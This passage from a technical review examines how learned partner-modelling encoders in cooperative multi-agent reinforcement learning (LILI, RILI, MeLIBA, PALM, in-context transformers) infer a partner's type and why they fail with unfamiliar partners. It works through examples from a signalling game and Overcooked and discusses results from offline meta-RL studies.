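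A single tower may not be enough to tell which rule the person follows. RILI's encoder is therefore a recurrent network that takes the last four interactions and outputs a z of ten numbers, again without a variance. Its decoder predicts only the rewards. In simulation, the agent trained with three partners who followed different rules, and after each interaction there was a 1% chance that the partner would change without notice. Averaged over the three partners, RILI outperformed LILI and SILI in all three test tasks. SILI, the system of Wang and colleagues, gives the agent extra reward for keeping its partner's strategy steady.

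When a partner follows an unfamiliar rule, Parekh and colleagues freeze the policy and continue to train only the encoder and decoder. The robot selects 10 to 80 varied trajectories from its earlier experience, uses the updated decoder to predict the reward each would get with the current partner, and carries out the best one. The idea is that pushing blocks works the same way with every partner, and only the value of a particular push changes. In simulation, this method adapted faster than training everything from scratch or continuing to train the policy too.

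They also tested the method with 18 people, who each built 35 towers. Six were told to build from the ends inwards, a rule that was not in the training population. The robot earned more than SILI did under all three building rules, although only about three people tested each combination of rule and algorithm. The method needs dozens of interactions because the encoder's weights have to change, so it offers little to a Bob who has 16 rounds. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that it can also fail when a new partner requires behaviour that the robot never learned with earlier partners.

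### MeLIBA and a belief that changes during play

Bob needs an estimate that improves during the game. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) describes MeLIBA, a system that trains an encoder to provide one. The encoder outputs a new mean and variance at every time step, and a decoder must predict all the partner's remaining actions in the game. This discourages the encoder from merely storing what just happened.

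The KL term also differs, comparing only the first belief with the standard Gaussian and each later belief with the one from the step before. This resembles Bayesian updating, where each posterior becomes the next prior, and it discourages large changes on slight evidence. It also makes the belief somewhat slower to adjust if the partner really does change.

MeLIBA splits z in two to handle partners whose behaviour changes. One part, m, describes what stays fixed about the partner, and the other, mₜ, describes its current state. If Alice changes code whenever Bob guesses wrong twice in a row, m would hold that rule, and mₜ would hold her current code and the number of recent errors.

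The policy receives the mean and the variance, so it can respond to uncertainty, as Bob does when he passes on a new letter. A policy that receives only one sampled z can't distinguish a confident belief from a vague one, so it has no direct reason to pass. The experiments give mixed support for including the variance. An earlier system that gives its policy only a sample did poorly in a 13-round game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each decides whether to swerve. It did as well as MeLIBA in a second game. The two systems also differ in other ways, so sampling may not fully explain the earlier system's poor result in Chicken.

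MeLIBA's description of its partner, z, has a fixed part and a changing part. In the game of Chicken, it played against three types of opponent, which swerved after the agent had swerved once, twice or three times in a row. The fixed part distinguished the three types after one or two rounds, and the changing part tracked the number of swerves. A version with only the fixed part never learned the game.

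In the second game, Treasure Hunt, two agents collect coloured coins and take them to matching banks. The partner follows one of three scripts: it prefers one colour, prefers the other, or alternates. MeLIBA averaged about 10 points, a recurrent policy with the same information but no decoder averaged 7.7, and a policy that could not adapt averaged 1.3. The gap between 10 and 7.7 is evidence that training a network to predict the partner's actions helps it learn to infer the partner's type. The test partners followed the same three scripts as the training partners, so the scores don't show how well this works with partners unlike those seen in training.

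### What should z have to predict?

The training target determines which differences between partners z keeps. Suppose Bob's encoder learns only to predict rewards. If he passes in every round, he scores zero with every Alice, and her code has no effect on the target. If he guesses 2 on the letter B and loses a point, B could still stand for 1, 3 or 4, and he gets the same reward in all three cases. An encoder that predicts Alice's letters has a different target for each code, whatever Bob does. He et al. make the same point about robots that assist people, where a low reward may reveal little about what the person was doing.

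Adding future states to the prediction target, as LILI does, helps when the partner affects what the ego agent observes. It doesn't help in the hidden-target game, because the hidden target's location affects only the reward, not where the agent's actions take it.

Training an encoder to predict actions can also make it preserve differences that don't matter. Two cooks may wait for the soup facing different ways, and separating them improves the encoder's predictions even though the ego agent should treat them alike. Training on rewards puts less pressure on the encoder to separate them. LILI also trains its encoder with part of its reinforcement-learning loss, which pushes z towards information that matters for the task. MeLIBA and LIAM don't use that loss to train their encoders, so what those encoders learn depends entirely on the prediction target.

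None of these targets trains the encoder to distinguish between partners who differ only in situations missing from the training data, such as when Bob guesses wrong twice in a row.

| System | What the decoder predicts | Does the encoder need rewards during play? | Partners it may confuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| LILI | States and rewards in the next game | Yes | Those who produce the same states and rewards |
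| RILI | Rewards only | Yes | Those who produce the same rewards by different behaviour |
| MeLIBA | The partner's future actions | Yes | Those who act alike in the situations recorded |
| LIAM | The partner's current observation and action | No | Those who look alike from the ego agent's position |

The third column matters because many real tasks provide no reward signal. A simulator can score a robot for scratching the right spot because the simulator contains the location of the itch, but a robot with a new patient has no such score. MeLIBA's dependence on reward is less obvious because it predicts actions, but its encoder also takes the ego agent's past rewards as input, so a designer would have to retrain it without them. Predicting actions has a different drawback because someone must record the partner's actions for training. *RecBayes* argues against methods that rely on such privileged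 information at any stage.

### Newer designs

Systems from 2025 and 2026 keep much of this structure but change individual parts. *PADiff* (2025) encodes a window of recent states as a mean and variance, then uses a sampled z to guide a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into an action. *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, which can draw directly on every entry in its window. The method models teammates only implicitly, so its representation only has to support good actions and accurate estimates of future reward.

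*Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) also uses a transformer, but trains it to identify which of the M teams in the training pool produced a trajectory. The transformer outputs a probability for each team, and these always sum to 1, so it cannot assign any probability to a team outside the pool. This method returns to a fixed list of types, with a learned classifier in place of the likelihood. The training target does not reward the network for representing what two teams have in common.

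*Dreaming of Others* (Leroy-Stone, 2026) proposes adding a partner model to a world model, which is a network that predicts how the environment will change so that an agent can practise in imagination. One part of the latent state would reconstruct the agent's observations, and the other would predict the teammate's next action. The agent could then practise with many imagined teammates. The paper reports no experiments.

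One can also test whether a trained agent's latent vector contains information about its partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) recorded an Overcooked agent's latent layer over 20 episodes with each partner and fitted a linear classifier to it. The classifier distinguished partners by how far through training they were. In one situation, with two onions in the first pot and one in the second, the agent also favoured the second pot more when its partner was well trained. The paper attributes this to an expectation that the partner would bring an onion too. This change in behaviour is better evidence than the classifier result alone, because a latent vector can contain information that the policy never uses.

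### Amortised inference

All these encoders rely on amortised inference, which Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, define as learning one function that maps any observation to its posterior. The usual alternative is to fit a separate posterior to each new set of data by searching for the mean and variance that best explain it. Training the function takes a lot of computation, but it can then be reused for each new observation. With a new partner, the encoder's weights stay fixed, and it maps the trajectory to μ and σ in what *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) describes as a single forward pass.

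The speed matters little for Bob, who has only 24 codes to check, but it matters more when z is continuous, because a direct calculation would have to test many values of z against the whole trajectory at every step.

But by trying those values, a direct method also finds out whether they fit. Suppose an Alice sends A for both 1 and 2, B for 3 and C for 4, which is not a valid code, and each number comes up twice in eight rounds. The best of Bob's 24 codes matches six rounds and misses two, so its likelihood is 0.9⁶ × (1/30)², or about 0.0006. If Alice instead followed a valid code without mistakes, the true code would have a likelihood of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. HBA's posteriors sum to 1 in both cases, so they don't show this difference, but Bob can see it in the likelihoods he has already calculated.

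The encoder converts the eight rounds into some μ and σ, and the policy acts on them. Neither checks whether this z would have led Alice to send those letters. The variance doesn't provide that check, because it is another output of the same function. A designer who kept the decoder could use it to run the check, and *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* does compare a decoder's predictions with what the partner then does.

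Encoders lose some accuracy even on the data they were trained on. Cremer and colleagues measured this loss on training images. They kept the decoder fixed and adjusted the mean and variance for each image separately until the objective stopped improving. The amortisation gap is the difference between this result and the encoder's. In their standard models, it made up about half of the total inference error for handwritten digits, 58% for pictures of clothing and 72% for small colour photographs. The figures could be quite different for partners in a game.

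Margossian and Blei prove that a flexible enough function can close this gap when each case has its own latent variable, independent of the others once the shared parameters are known. The result applies to a set of Alices who each keep one code for a whole game, if the encoder takes in the whole game. The function can't close the gap in general when each moment's latent variable depends on the previous one, as with a partner who changes during play. Even in the first case, the proof covers only how well the function fits the data at hand, so it doesn't guarantee a good fit to a new kind of trajectory.

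*BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for amortised inference, explains that a neural estimator given new kinds of data may not return the posterior of the assumed model. Its answer may instead reflect its training data and the network's own tendencies. A conventional sampling method that has converged still gives the correct posterior for the assumed model, even if that model describes reality badly. In Bob's case, the conventional method would return the best available mixture of 24 wrong codes, while the encoder might return a z that matches neither Alice's behaviour nor any reasonable weighting of the codes he knows.

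## Why does an encoder misread behaviour unlike its training data?

An encoder's training objective is an average over the trajectories in its training set, so two encoders that agree on all of those trajectories get the same score, even if they differ widely on other trajectories. Factors such as the network's architecture and random starting weights determine which of the two training produces. The difference hardly matters while partners behave like the simulated ones, but the two encoders may give opposite answers about a new kind of partner.

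### A fetcher who often stands still

Consider an invented example from Overcooked with two kinds of simulated partner. Fetchers choose onions in 80% of their tasks and stand idle 10% of the time. Servers choose onions in 20% of their tasks and stand idle 50% of the time. The encoder has learned to calculate

z = onion share − idle share

which averages 0.7 for fetchers and −0.3 for servers. The policy treats any partner above the halfway point, 0.2, as a fetcher. Over a long enough window, this is right for every simulated partner.

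Now suppose the partner is a person who also chooses onions in 80% of her tasks but is idle 65% of the time. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* reports that people take only three or four actions in the time a simulated cook takes ten, so this figure is realistic. Her z is 0.8 − 0.65 = 0.15, so the agent treats her as a server and fetches the onions itself.

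Two simpler rules would have worked just as well in training. A rule that uses only the onion share, with the boundary at 0.5, classifies the person correctly, while one that uses only the idle share, with the boundary at 0.3, misclassifies her. There is no way to tell from the training data which of the three rules will work for her. The combined rule even has an advantage in training, because a fetcher may happen to take few onions in a short window, and its low idle share then helps to identify it.

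Machine-learning researchers call a clue like idleness a shortcut. In training, idleness went with the server's role, but people also stand still for other reasons, such as working out which key to press. A training population with some slow fetchers and some quick servers would have penalised the encoder for relying on idleness.

### Would a likelihood do better?

The agent could instead calculate likelihoods, using types that describe only the choice of task. After four onion tasks and one other, the fetcher type has a likelihood of 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 0.082, and the server type has 0.2⁴ × 0.8, or about 0.0013. That favours the fetcher by 64 to 1, and the person's idling doesn't affect this ratio.

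More detailed types would also include the probability that the partner is idle at any moment. Each idle moment then favours the server by 5 to 1 (0.5/0.1), and each active moment favours the fetcher by 1.8 to 1 (0.9/0.5). If the partner is idle in 13 of the 20 moments the agent checks, those moments together favour the server by 5¹³/1.8⁷, or about 20 million to 1. With the task choices included, the odds still favour the server by about 310,000 to 1. Six moments, four of them idle, would have been enough to outweigh the task choices, which favour the fetcher.

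This answer is as wrong as the encoder's and far more confident, since the encoder gave her a z of 0.15, which is close to the boundary. Part of the confidence is spurious because idle moments come in runs, and a formula that treats them as independent counts one long pause many times.

A likelihood therefore helps only if the types model the right things. The designer could give each role a slow and a quick version, in the same proportions. Idling would then favour neither role, and the odds would return to 64 to 1. But she has to foresee that pace and role can vary separately, and if she does, she can also add slow fetchers to an encoder's training population. Explicit types are still easier to check, because she can read the assumed idle rates and question them, whereas in an encoder the same assumption is spread over thousands of weights.

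### A familiar partner with a new teammate

An encoder can also fail with a partner from its own training population if that partner now has a different teammate. For a partner of type θ, the probability of a whole trajectory is

p(τ | θ) = p(s₁) ∏ₜ π_ego(xₜ | Hₜ) × π(aₜ | Hₜ, θ) × T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, xₜ, aₜ)

where x is the ego agent's action, a is the partner's, H is the history so far and T is the game's rule for the next state. When HBA compares two types, every factor except the partner's is the same for both and cancels. A new ego agent changes which situations come up, but it doesn't change how HBA weighs the partner's action in each. An encoder takes in the whole trajectory and has to learn from examples which parts to ignore.

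The encoder may never learn this if the ego agent's actions in the training data also depended on the partner's type. Suppose the recordings of the signalling game come from 24 pairs that had trained together, one pair for each code. Every recorded guess is correct, so the guess always equals the revealed number, and the encoder can read the code from either. A new Bob starts out believing that B stands for 2. He guesses 2, but the number turns out to be 3. If the encoder relies on the guesses, it will treat his own guess as evidence and output a code in which B stands for 2, so he will repeat the mistake every time B comes up.

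How often a partner takes each action also depends on its teammate. A cook who fetches onions only when the pots are empty will fetch more of them if the teammate never does than if the teammate always does. Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, distinguish what a policy does in each state, π(a | s), from how often it visits each state and takes each action, p(s) and p(a). If these frequencies are enough to separate the training policies, an encoder can learn to rely on them, and then fail when a familiar policy visits different states.

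Familiar actions can also combine in unfamiliar ways. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a paper on learning to drive from recorded traffic, calls this "interaction distribution shift". A car's path may be common in the recordings but rare in combination with what the surrounding cars are doing. Similarly, each cook in Overcooked may often carry a dish in the training data, but the two may hardly ever do so at the same time.

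One possible remedy is to show the encoder each partner with several teammates. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games*, did this with simplified poker. They trained the encoder to give similar vectors to two games by the same player against different opponents, and dissimilar vectors to games by different players. From a single new game, a simple classifier could then pick the right player out of 500 48% of the time in one version of poker and 58% in a larger one, compared with 26% and 39% for an older method. The older encoder also had a different architecture and objective, so the pairing of games may not explain the gain. The opponents all came from one population, so the result doesn't show how well the encoder would work with a new kind of opponent.

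### How one misreading leads to another

A wrong z does more harm when the best responses differ more. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) describes control problems with a hidden setting of +1 or −1. The two settings can be easy to tell apart in principle, but an agent that mistakes one for the other applies the opposite control and fails at once.

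Overcooked is more forgiving, but a poor response can change what the partner does next. When the agent goes for the onions, it gets in the person's way. Suppose her waiting rises to 75% of the time and she turns to other tasks more often, so that her onion share falls to 60%. Her z drops from 0.15 to −0.15, so she looks more like a server, although she would still rather fetch. She is also further from anything in the training data, because she mostly takes onions but spends so much time idle. If she gives up and serves, the misreading becomes correct, and the pair may do well enough with the roles swapped. If she keeps trying to fetch, both cooks crowd round the onions and the soup is delayed.

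This feedback happens only if the partner or the kitchen responds to the ego agent. If Alice's code is fixed, a wrong z lowers Bob's score but doesn't make her behaviour any stranger.

The policy can also fail when the encoder captures the right information, because new behaviour may produce a z in a region where the policy never trained. Training constrains the policy's response to such a z no more than it constrains the encoder's response to an unfamiliar trajectory.

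### Evidence from offline meta-reinforcement learning

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* cites this kind of brittleness, particularly with human partners, as its reason for not encoding a new partner's trajectory directly, but it doesn't compare its system with a version that does. The closest controlled evidence comes from offline meta-reinforcement learning, where an agent trains on recordings from many tasks and must then identify a new task from a short sample of experience, called the context. An encoder turns the context into z.

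In most of these studies, a separate specialist produced the recordings for each task, so the encoder can learn to recognise the specialist instead of the task. Yuan and Lu (2022), in *Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, give the example of an agent that must reach a hidden goal. Each specialist heads straight for its own goal, so the encoder can infer the goal from the direction of travel and ignore the rewards. It will then infer the wrong goal when the context comes from an agent that went somewhere else.

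*Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Online Self-Supervision* (Pong, Nair and colleagues, 2022), first posted in 2021, includes an early test. A simulated four-legged robot had to run in a direction that it could infer only from rewards. Pong and colleagues kept the policy the same and changed only the history they fed to the encoder. The robot ran in many directions, as the different tasks required, when the histories came from the recordings, but only up and to the left on a map of its positions when it had collected the histories itself. Pong and colleagues suggest that even harmless differences could have this effect, such as a human operator's recorded movements being smooth while the robot's own are jittery.

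The proposed remedy, SMAC, gives the robot extra practice in which a learned model supplies the rewards in place of real ones. Afterwards the robot ran in many directions with either kind of history. In all six test environments, SMAC performed nearly as well as a system that had practised with real rewards. The encoder's weights stayed frozen during the extra practice, which suggests that its vectors already contained much of the necessary information but the policy could not use it.

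Yuan and Lu tested the encoder more directly by swapping the agent that collected the context. In the task below, a simulated robot must run at a target speed, and scores closer to zero are better. PEARL trains its encoder using the errors of its value function, which estimates future reward. FOCAL trains its encoder to give similar vectors to contexts recorded in the same task and different vectors to contexts from other tasks. CORRO is Yuan and Lu's own method.

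| Encoder | Context from the task's own specialist | Context from an agent trained on another task | Context from random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | −31.2 | −242.7 | −35.4 |
| FOCAL | −38.0 | −204.1 | −41.6 |
| CORRO | −33.7 | −89.7 | −42.9 |
| Trained with true task labels | −31.6 | −32.1 | −37.6 |

Contexts collected with random actions did far less damage than contexts collected by another task's specialist. The recordings included each specialist's early training, when it probably moved almost at random, so random contexts may not have been new to the encoder. A steady run at the wrong speed also suggests a particular wrong task, which random movement doesn't. The idle fetcher was misread in the same way, because it resembled a server.

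Performance hardly dropped for the encoder trained with the true target speeds. The recordings therefore contained enough information to identify the task reliably, and the network could learn to use it, but the other training objectives didn't make it do so. Designers of simulated partners often know the partners' settings and could supply labels too. But the labels "fetcher" and "server" would not have helped with the idle fetcher, because idleness also predicted those labels.

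The collapse did not happen in every task. PEARL's score fell only from 259 to 255 when a walking robot had to adapt to changes in its mass and friction.

CORRO trains its encoder on single steps and compares what different tasks would return for the same state and action, so the encoder can't identify the task from the specialist's choice of action. A version with single steps but without the matched comparisons scored −97.6 after the swap, while FOCAL with CORRO's loss, still trained on whole trajectories, scored −208.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from using single steps. That would be a serious drawback with partners, because an Alice who changes her code after two wrong guesses in a row can be recognised only over several rounds.

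Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation*, studied agents trained only on recordings of successes. A new agent usually fails at first, and the encoder's training data contained no failures. On 50 sets of robot-arm tasks, where 1 is an expert's score, FOCAL averaged 0.67 when given an expert's context and 0.53 when it collected its own. MACAW, which adapts by updating its weights instead of encoding a context, fell from 0.68 to 0.18, so the problem isn't confined to encoders.

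Their remedy, IDAQ, keeps only the attempts with the highest scores, on the assumption that these most resemble the recordings. It averaged 0.73. On a smaller set of tasks, they also tried rejecting attempts that learned models predicted badly or that several models disagreed about, but these filters mostly did worse. Models trained only on successes may all predict success, and so agree even when they are wrong.

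Bob couldn't use a filter based on scores. If his old code differs from the new Alice's in B and C, he gets only the rounds with A and D right. Throwing out the other rounds would remove all the evidence that her code is different.

In December 2024, Nakhaeinezhadfard, Scannell and Pajarinen (2024), in *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, raised other objections to filtering. It takes extra attempts, it depends on a well-chosen threshold, and on an unfamiliar task it may reject everything. Their method, ER-TRL, tries to remove information about the specialist from z. The information that z shares with the specialist's policy π is

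I(z; π) = H(π) − H(π | z)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The encoder has no influence on H(π), so it can reduce the shared information only by raising H(π | z), which means making the specialist's actions harder to guess from z. In practice, a second network learns to imitate the recorded actions from the state and z, and the encoder trains to make those imitations as varied as possible.

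Scores are scaled so that random actions get 0 and an expert gets 100. With PEARL, a robot that had to reach a goal scored 99 when it was given a recorded context and 49 when it collected its own. With ER-TRL, the score fell from 108 to 93. When the goals were further away than any in training, ER-TRL's score also dropped sharply, from 79 to 49. Removing the specialist's traces seemed to help more in environments where the specialists behaved less alike, though the correlation was just short of statistical significance.

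The problem persists in work from 2026. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MetaSTAR, which learns z partly by predicting how the environment will change. When a four-legged robot had to run in a hidden direction, MetaSTAR scored 236 with recorded contexts and 230 with contexts it collected itself, while FOCAL fell from 194 to 115. But MetaSTAR's score fell from −33 to −60 on a task that required running at a target speed, and from 42 to 21 on a navigation task with sparse rewards.

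*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that an encoder trained only to tell tasks apart, as in FOCAL, may leave out what varies between them, and adds a loss for predicting several steps ahead. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) shows that large pretrained behaviour models also infer tasks badly when the environment's physics changes. It proposes choosing the task estimate that performs best under the worst physics in a plausible range.

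### What carries over to partners

The encoder in these studies has to identify the task regardless of which agent collected the data, just as a partner encoder has to identify the partner regardless of which ego agent played with them. An experimenter could run the same swap test on a partner encoder by keeping the partner and the policy fixed, feeding the encoder histories from different ego agents, and checking whether z and the score change.

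Applying ER-TRL's penalty to both cooks' actions would remove information about the partner as well as the ego agent from the encoder's output, so the penalty should cover only the ego agent's actions. The encoder still needs those actions as input, because it can't recognise an Alice who reacts to Bob's wrong guesses unless its input includes what he guessed.

Qian and colleagues separate the states and actions in the context from the rewards and next states that follow. They want z to keep the information that the rewards and next states add to the states and actions. A partner's action affects the next state, so this division preserves that effect. But the current state also contains evidence of the partner's earlier actions, such as the pot she filled a minute ago, and z would lose this evidence if it left out current states.

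Removing the influence of the data collector also doesn't prepare an encoder for a new kind of task or partner. When the four-legged robot had to run in directions outside its training range, MetaSTAR scored 59 in the final episode, compared with 269 for directions inside that range.

Kang and Narasimhan's experiments are closer to partner modelling because z must describe the behaviour itself. They kept each policy the same and changed which states or actions appeared in the test data. Their own method fits z to the observed actions in 40 steps, using a frozen decoder and no encoder. On the two larger datasets from a simulated hopping robot, a simple classifier could identify the policy perfectly from these fitted vectors, but its accuracy fell when it used vectors from encoders. Some encoders still predicted actions well, so good predictions are weak evidence that z identifies the partner.

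The fitted vectors tied with the best encoder on one artificial dataset and did worse at identifying chess players. They were the most accurate at identifying Formula 1 drivers on an unfamiliar track, though every method had low accuracy. All of these tests used recorded behaviour, and no agent had to act on the vectors.

Fitting z would also have misidentified the person in the kitchen as a server. If the decoder has learned from simulated cooks that servers are the ones who stand still, a server's vector will still best fit someone who was idle in 13 of 20 moments.

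## How much does performance fall with unfamiliar simulated partners?

In simulation, an experimenter can choose which partners an agent trains with and which it meets only in the test. In 2022, He and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind with robots that assist people who have limited movement. With users unlike those in training, the robot's score fell by between a sixth and a half. Results were worse in a larger test in 2026, where agents often did little better than random play. Either result could mean that the agent misread its partner, but there are other explanations, and few experiments distinguish between them.

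### Robots that help unfamiliar users

The 2022 system, PALM, uses an encoder that takes the last four time steps and outputs a distribution over a z of four numbers. A decoder then predicts the person's next action from z. Training minimises

‖D(z) − aₜ₊₁‖² + β KL( q(z | τ) ‖ p(z) )

Here D(z) is the decoder's prediction and aₜ₊₁ is the next change in the person's pose, which a robot can observe. Squared error replaces the log-probability in the earlier objective because a movement is a set of continuous numbers rather than one of four letters. The policy learns mostly by copying an expert robot that trained with that user, and partly from reward.

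In the first task, a two-jointed robot arm pushes a person, represented by a point, towards a hidden target on a circle. The robot can find the target's direction only by touch. On contact, the person pushes at right angles to that direction, with a strength that varies from person to person. The 36 training users have targets in three quarters of the circle, and the 12 test users have theirs in the remaining quarter.

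In the second task, a robot arm on a wheelchair has to scratch an itch on a person's right arm. The person can move that arm and the upper chest, and the robot must infer the location of the itch from these movements. He and colleagues trained simulated people and robots together for each itch position. They penalised the simulated people for effort, so a larger penalty produces a less active person. They divided the person's arm into four areas and held one out for testing. In the simplest version, all the itches lie along a line. The next version spreads them over the whole surface of the arm, and the hardest also varies the effort penalty across three levels.

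The scores below are scaled so that an oracle's reward is 1. The recurrent policy has a memory but no decoder or separate z.

| Task | PALM: familiar / unfamiliar users | PALM after adapting to the unfamiliar user | Recurrent policy: familiar / unfamiliar users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.72 / 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.62 / 0.27 |
| Scratching, itches on a line | 0.75 / 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.79 / 0.25 |
| Scratching, whole arm | 0.58 / 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.44 / 0.40 |
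| Scratching, three activity levels | 0.34 / 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.16 |

In the simplest scratching task, the recurrent policy did slightly better than PALM with familiar users but only about half as well with unfamiliar ones. A designer who tested only with familiar users would have chosen the wrong system. An encoder with a latent variable for every time step showed the same pattern. When the itches covered the whole arm, it scored 0.70 with familiar users, against PALM's 0.58, but only 0.31 with unfamiliar ones.

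A small drop in score can also be misleading, because an agent that ignores its partner would lose nothing. In the two harder scratching tasks, the recurrent policy lost only about a tenth of its score, a smaller share than PALM lost, but it started from a lower score.

He and colleagues also compared PALM with LILI, RILI, a feed-forward network and RMA, a method developed for legged robots. RMA first trains a policy that receives a fact about each training user, such as the itch position, and then trains a recurrent network to estimate that fact from the interaction. PALM did best with unfamiliar users overall. Of the other methods, RILI and the feed-forward network did best in the simplest scratching task, but they did worse as the users became more varied.

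Plots of z suggest that PALM led because it placed unfamiliar users roughly where they belonged. In the reaching task, where the ideal map of the users is a ring, PALM produced most of a ring from the training users and placed the unfamiliar users roughly in the gap. LILI, RILI, RMA and the recurrent policy produced no ring. In the simplest scratching task, PALM correctly placed the unfamiliar users with those whose itches were on the upper arm, and RMA did not. PALM's score in the reaching task still fell by nearly half, perhaps because its policy had never trained with vectors from the gap. The test was also fairly easy, because the missing quarter of the circle has familiar users on either side.

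PALM's lead over the other methods was smaller in another task, where the robot had to wash a patch of the person's forearm. He et al. suggest that a robot can do well at this task just by staying in contact with the forearm, because the simulated person may turn the arm to bring the patch to the robot.

### Adapting to a new user

To adapt to an unfamiliar user, PALM records the user's movements and takes one to five gradient steps on the encoder and decoder, with the same loss as in training. The policy doesn't change. Unlike LILI and RILI, PALM needs no rewards for this.

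Adaptation raised all four scores slightly, by 0.05 in the reaching task, about 15% of what PALM had lost, and by 0.01 to 0.03 in the scratching tasks. But He and colleagues trained each system only three times, and in the reaching task the standard deviation across those runs was 0.13 after adaptation. Before it can adapt, the robot also needs 2,500 time steps of data from the new user, which take 150 seconds and amount to 25 full scratching episodes. During that time the user gets help from the unadapted robot.

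He and colleagues also tested PALM with parts removed. Without the prediction loss, the score with unfamiliar users fell from 0.38 to 0.30 in the reaching task but rose slightly, from 0.48 to 0.50, in the simplest scratching task. The largest drop came from training the encoder first, on the expert robots' trajectories, and then freezing it while the policy learned. This version scored 0.24 in the reaching task and 0.21 in the simplest scratching task. Its encoder had seen only users helped by experts, and then had to interpret users helped by a learner. The low scores fit the earlier account of encoders that fail when a familiar partner has a new teammate, but they could also mean that the policy was worse with all users.

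### Transformers that adapt without new training

A newer approach, in-context reinforcement learning, does not change any weights during play. The agent is a transformer that takes a long record of recent play as input and is meant to have learned in training to adjust its actions to that record. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) used their benchmark, ICRL4AHT, to test two such methods in OvercookedV2, a harder version of the cooking game. Each cook sees only the 5 × 5 area around it, the recipe can change after every correct delivery, and a wrong soup carries a 20-point penalty.

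Algorithm Distillation (AD) trains the transformer to predict each next action in other agents' learning histories, from their first episodes to their last. If the transformer can predict how a learner improves, it should improve in the same way when it plays. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) is given a sample of play with a partner and learns to predict what a fully trained agent would do next with that partner. In the signalling game, AD's training data would be long series of games in which a learner gradually works out one Alice's code. Each training example for DPT would contain a few rounds with an Alice, the next letter and the right guess.

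Jing and colleagues made the histories by training a new agent with each of 80 partners that had learned to play by reinforcement learning. For the test, they wrote four families of partners by hand. The least capable family concentrates on finding out the recipe and does little without help. The second keeps mainly to its own part of the kitchen. Partners in the third each specialise in a job, such as fetching ingredients or serving. The fourth does whatever scores highest on a formula for usefulness and needs hardly any help. Learned and hand-written partners typically chose different actions in more than half of the situations sampled. One track of the benchmark puts the new partners in six familiar kitchens, and the other puts them in two new ones.

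| Kitchens | AD | DPT | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four easier familiar layouts | 12.8 | 12.8 | 11.0 |
| Demo Cook Wide (familiar) | 5.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| Test Time Wide (familiar) | −7.9 | −15.9 | 0.0 |
| All six familiar layouts | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Two new layouts | 2.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

In the four easier layouts, the partners seem to have earned almost all the points. Both transformers scored exactly 40 with the most capable partner family, compared with between 35 and 40 for random play, and exactly 0 with the two least capable families. Some of these layouts have a button that shows the recipe but deducts 5 points when pressed, and random presses probably explain most of the transformers' small lead over random play. The lead disappears in Test Time Simple, which has no such button.

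In Test Time Wide, the transformers hurt the team's score. With the least capable family, AD averaged −18.0 and DPT −23.4, equivalent to roughly one wrong soup per episode, while random play scored 0. In one of the new kitchens, a training layout turned upside down, the most capable family earned 17.9 points alongside random play but only about 3 alongside either transformer.

Each agent played 100 episodes with the same partner, so its scores should have risen if it was learning about that partner. On average, however, scores were hardly higher in the last 20 episodes than in the first 20. Flat scores are weak evidence of a failure to learn when the partner earns its 40 points alone, but Jing and colleagues found almost no upward trend in other cases either.

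They tried several changes, but the overall result stayed the same. They gave the transformers up to 10,000 steps of past play, made the networks larger, replaced the transformer with a recurrent network, and tested a method that learns to maximise reward from the same recordings. Adding the partner's actions to AD's input raised its average from 8.1 to 9.0 in the familiar kitchens but lowered it from 2.6 to about −0.5 in the new ones.

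A milder test paired the transformers with learned partners they had not trained with. Scores in familiar kitchens were moderately better than with the hand-written partners, but the agents still barely improved during play. Unfamiliar behaviour may therefore account for some of the low scores, but it doesn't explain the lack of improvement. The agents couldn't adapt even to the kind of partner they trained with, so they probably never learned to infer much about partners. If so, unfamiliar partners had little inference to disrupt. ICRL4AHT is good evidence that these methods fail to adapt, but weaker evidence that unfamiliar partners cause the failure.

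### Weak partners and unfamiliar situations

The score of 0 with the least capable family is also hard to interpret without knowing how well anyone could do with those partners. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for experiments on ad hoc teamwork, deals with this by dividing the agent's return by that of a best response to the same partner:

J(π, π_k) / J(BR(π_k), π_k)

An exact best response is usually infeasible to compute, so the library's developers mostly estimated it by training an agent with each partner alone. Agents trained with many partners sometimes scored higher than these estimates, so those estimates were too low. The developers think experience with varied partners helped these agents cope with partners that are hard to learn to play with when training with them alone. They raised those estimates, but any that are still too low make an agent's score look closer to the best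 possible than it is.

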